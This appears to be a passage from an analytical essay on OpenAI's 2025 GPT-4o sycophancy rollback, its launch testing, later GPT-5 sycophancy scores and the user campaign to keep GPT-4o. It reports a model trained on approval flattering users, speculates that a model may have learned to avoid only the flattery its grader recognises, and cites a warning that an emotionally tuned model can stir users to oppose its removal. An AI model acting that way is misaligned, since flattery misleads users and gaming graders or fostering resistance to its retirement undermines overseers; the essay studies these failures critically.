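In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on "short-term feedback", which had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". In its second, on 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

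Each change had looked beneficial individually, but small changes can combine to reverse a model's usual answer. In an invented example, a correction earns 0.25 points more combined reward than a congratulation before the update, and each of three changes moves the balance 0.15 points towards the congratulation. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, training to the optimum with $\beta = 0.2$ produces congratulations 22% of the time before the update, 38% with any one of the changes and 73% with all three.

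Memory may also have contributed, by giving the chatbot more of the user's opinions to agree with. OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. An effect from memory is plausible because the models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested also agreed more when they had a profile of the user.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from inside the company, that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But OpenAI hasn't published the weights it used in training, or a comparison with a model trained without the new reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from that reward.

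### The launch decision

Engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these on some users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The model was also trained on clicks, so the tests partly measured what training had rewarded. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a more flattering model does better in both training and testing, so the tests can't reveal the problem.

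The offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of prompts, also looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. The only warning came from expert testers who had spent time talking to the model, some of whom said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

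### What users' approval selected

The case supports the view that approval training makes chatbots indifferent to reasons, because users' approval affected the model's answers during training and then helped HH win against the other candidates. If users preferred HH partly for its flattery, then on the selected-effects theory, part of the flattery's function was to please them. But users may have preferred HH because it was better at something else, with flattery as a by-product. A breakdown of the A/B results by type of question could help settle this, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

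OpenAI said it changed the system prompt to reduce much of the harm quickly. If that worked, the model probably already had the knowledge to give better answers, since a general instruction can't teach it which businesses are likely to fail. Klenk's counterfactual test checks for this kind of gap between what a model has learned and what it tells people. However, the new instructions may have made the model less enthusiastic about good ideas as well as bad ones. OpenAI also later acknowledged that system prompts affect a model's output less than further training does.

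### Whether users changed their minds

A defender of indirect reason-tracking can point to the backlash. Perhaps people enjoyed the flattery in single answers but saw through it once they noticed that everyone was getting it. Ratings collected later might then have revealed the fault. OpenAI drew a similar lesson and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

It isn't clear, though, that the same people changed their minds. The A/B testers were a small group, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to OpenAI's "most vocal users". Suppose the update raised the share of positive ratings from 60% to 63% among nine in ten users and lowered it from 60% to 45% among the rest. The overall share would rise to 61.2%, so the update would beat the old version in the A/B test even though a tenth of users liked it much less.

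Measuring long-term satisfaction might not have exposed the problem either. Coming back every day is a longer-term sign of satisfaction than a click, and HH did better on that measure too. Unlike the buyers in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, a person can return to ChatGPT for months without finding out whether her ideas deserved its praise.

The primary reward signal is better evidence for indirect reason-tracking, but only if it came from people's judgments. OpenAI didn't explain in either statement what the signal consisted of, and this omission matters more than the missing weights. If it was a reward model trained on careful comparisons by hired annotators, then one form of approval had been restraining the faults of another. If it relied mainly on written rules or automatic checks, the case suggests instead that approval needs an outside restraint.

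### What the company knew

The episode closely fits the standard for institutional carelessness. OpenAI could foresee the problem, because its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". It could have kept the existing version while it investigated. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

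The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. A member of the team said the team had told the company that HH felt off. Both accounts could be literally true if the Slack discussion wasn't part of the formal testing. But if those who approved the launch knew about the discussion, they went ahead despite a specific concern, which is worse than overlooking a vague one.

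Unlike the site owner in Klenk's A/B-testing example, OpenAI's staff looked at the winning version, and some of them disliked it. In the company's defence, testers may often feel uneasy about versions that turn out to be fine, and nobody has published how often their earlier hunches were right. The company also withdrew the update quickly and explained its mistake in unusual detail.

OpenAI's choice of which version to restore is harder to defend. The company said that this version, known internally as GG, gave "more balanced responses". But GG was the March update, and Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Those improvements benefited users, but by then the company knew about the fault and was choosing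 how much of it to accept.

OpenAI's choice to restore GG may have mattered more than its launch of HH. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH can't explain most of them because it was the default for only a few days. GG and later versions were in use for months. The cases don't show that sycophancy caused the crises, but they are a reason to give GG as much attention as HH.

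Outsiders also don't know who approved the launch. Georgetown Law (2025) proposed in November that AI companies publish who authorizes each release, and asked what share of their training data rewards agreement, flattery or emotional reinforcement.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let some users try updates early, and to announce even small updates with their known limitations. Experts quoted by Fortune (2025) said that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how developers train models.

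OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5, released in August 2025, by scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the average sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% rarer for free users and 75% rarer for paying users.

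These large improvements suggest that a company can reduce sycophancy a good deal by training against it directly. But OpenAI didn't say whether the same grader supplied both the reward and the test scores. If so, the model may have learned partly to avoid the kinds of flattery that this grader recognizes.

Later reports concentrate on a related problem, unhealthy emotional dependence on the chatbot. By November 2025, OpenAI routinely tested for this before launch. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, the share of answers that broke its rules on emotional reliance had fallen from 31% in August's default model to 1.4% in October's. It then rose to 5.5% in the more conversational GPT-5.1 Instant, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). OpenAI called this a slight regression and released the model. The addendum contains no sycophancy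 score.

Something similar happened in August 2026. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with OpenAI's policies, a statistically significant drop from 96.7% for the previous default model. OpenAI released the model after online experiments showed no increase in undesirable responses. Unlike in April 2025, these experiments checked for bad answers and not only for user satisfaction. But the published results don't make clear how bad a test result has to be to stop a launch.

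### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users objected. Some said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. The model users wanted back had been nearly three times as sycophantic as GPT-5 in OpenAI's own test.

Users had various reasons for wanting to keep the model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts on X. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, and about 13% described depending on it for things like creative work. Other users objected to losing the choice. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The sample includes only people who posted under the campaign's hashtag, so it can't show what most users thought.

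OpenAI responded to the complaints partly by making GPT-5 friendlier, with touches like "Good question" and "Great start". It said in an announcement, quoted in the OpenAI forum discussion *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. This was the right thing to check because Ibrahim and colleagues had found that training for warmth could make models less accurate. In October, Altman promised a version that would behave "more like what people liked about 4o", as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts. The same month, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo setting a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

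OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. Campaigners complained of broken promises and too little notice, and some users tried to build their own versions. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure counts everyone who uses ChatGPT, it understates the model's popularity among users who had access to it. For example, if 5% of users had access, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access.

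*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the campaign as grief over a lost attachment, not a rational assessment of the newer models' abilities. It also reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If so, the model's influence partly produced the approval that is supposed to justify it. But people also campaign to save libraries and local pubs they are attached to, and their attachment doesn't show that they are wrong about what is good for them. If a company treated every protest as a result of manipulation, it would have an excuse to ignore any complaint.

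The two protests also make it harder to argue that time and reflection correct people's first reactions. In April 2025 users rejected a flattering version within days, while in August others defended GPT-4o after using it for months. The August users' approval is good evidence that they enjoyed talking to the model and wanted to continue, which a company has reason to consider, but it is weaker evidence that the model's advice was sound. To judge the advice, researchers would need to track the results of the plans the model had praised, including those of users who never complained.
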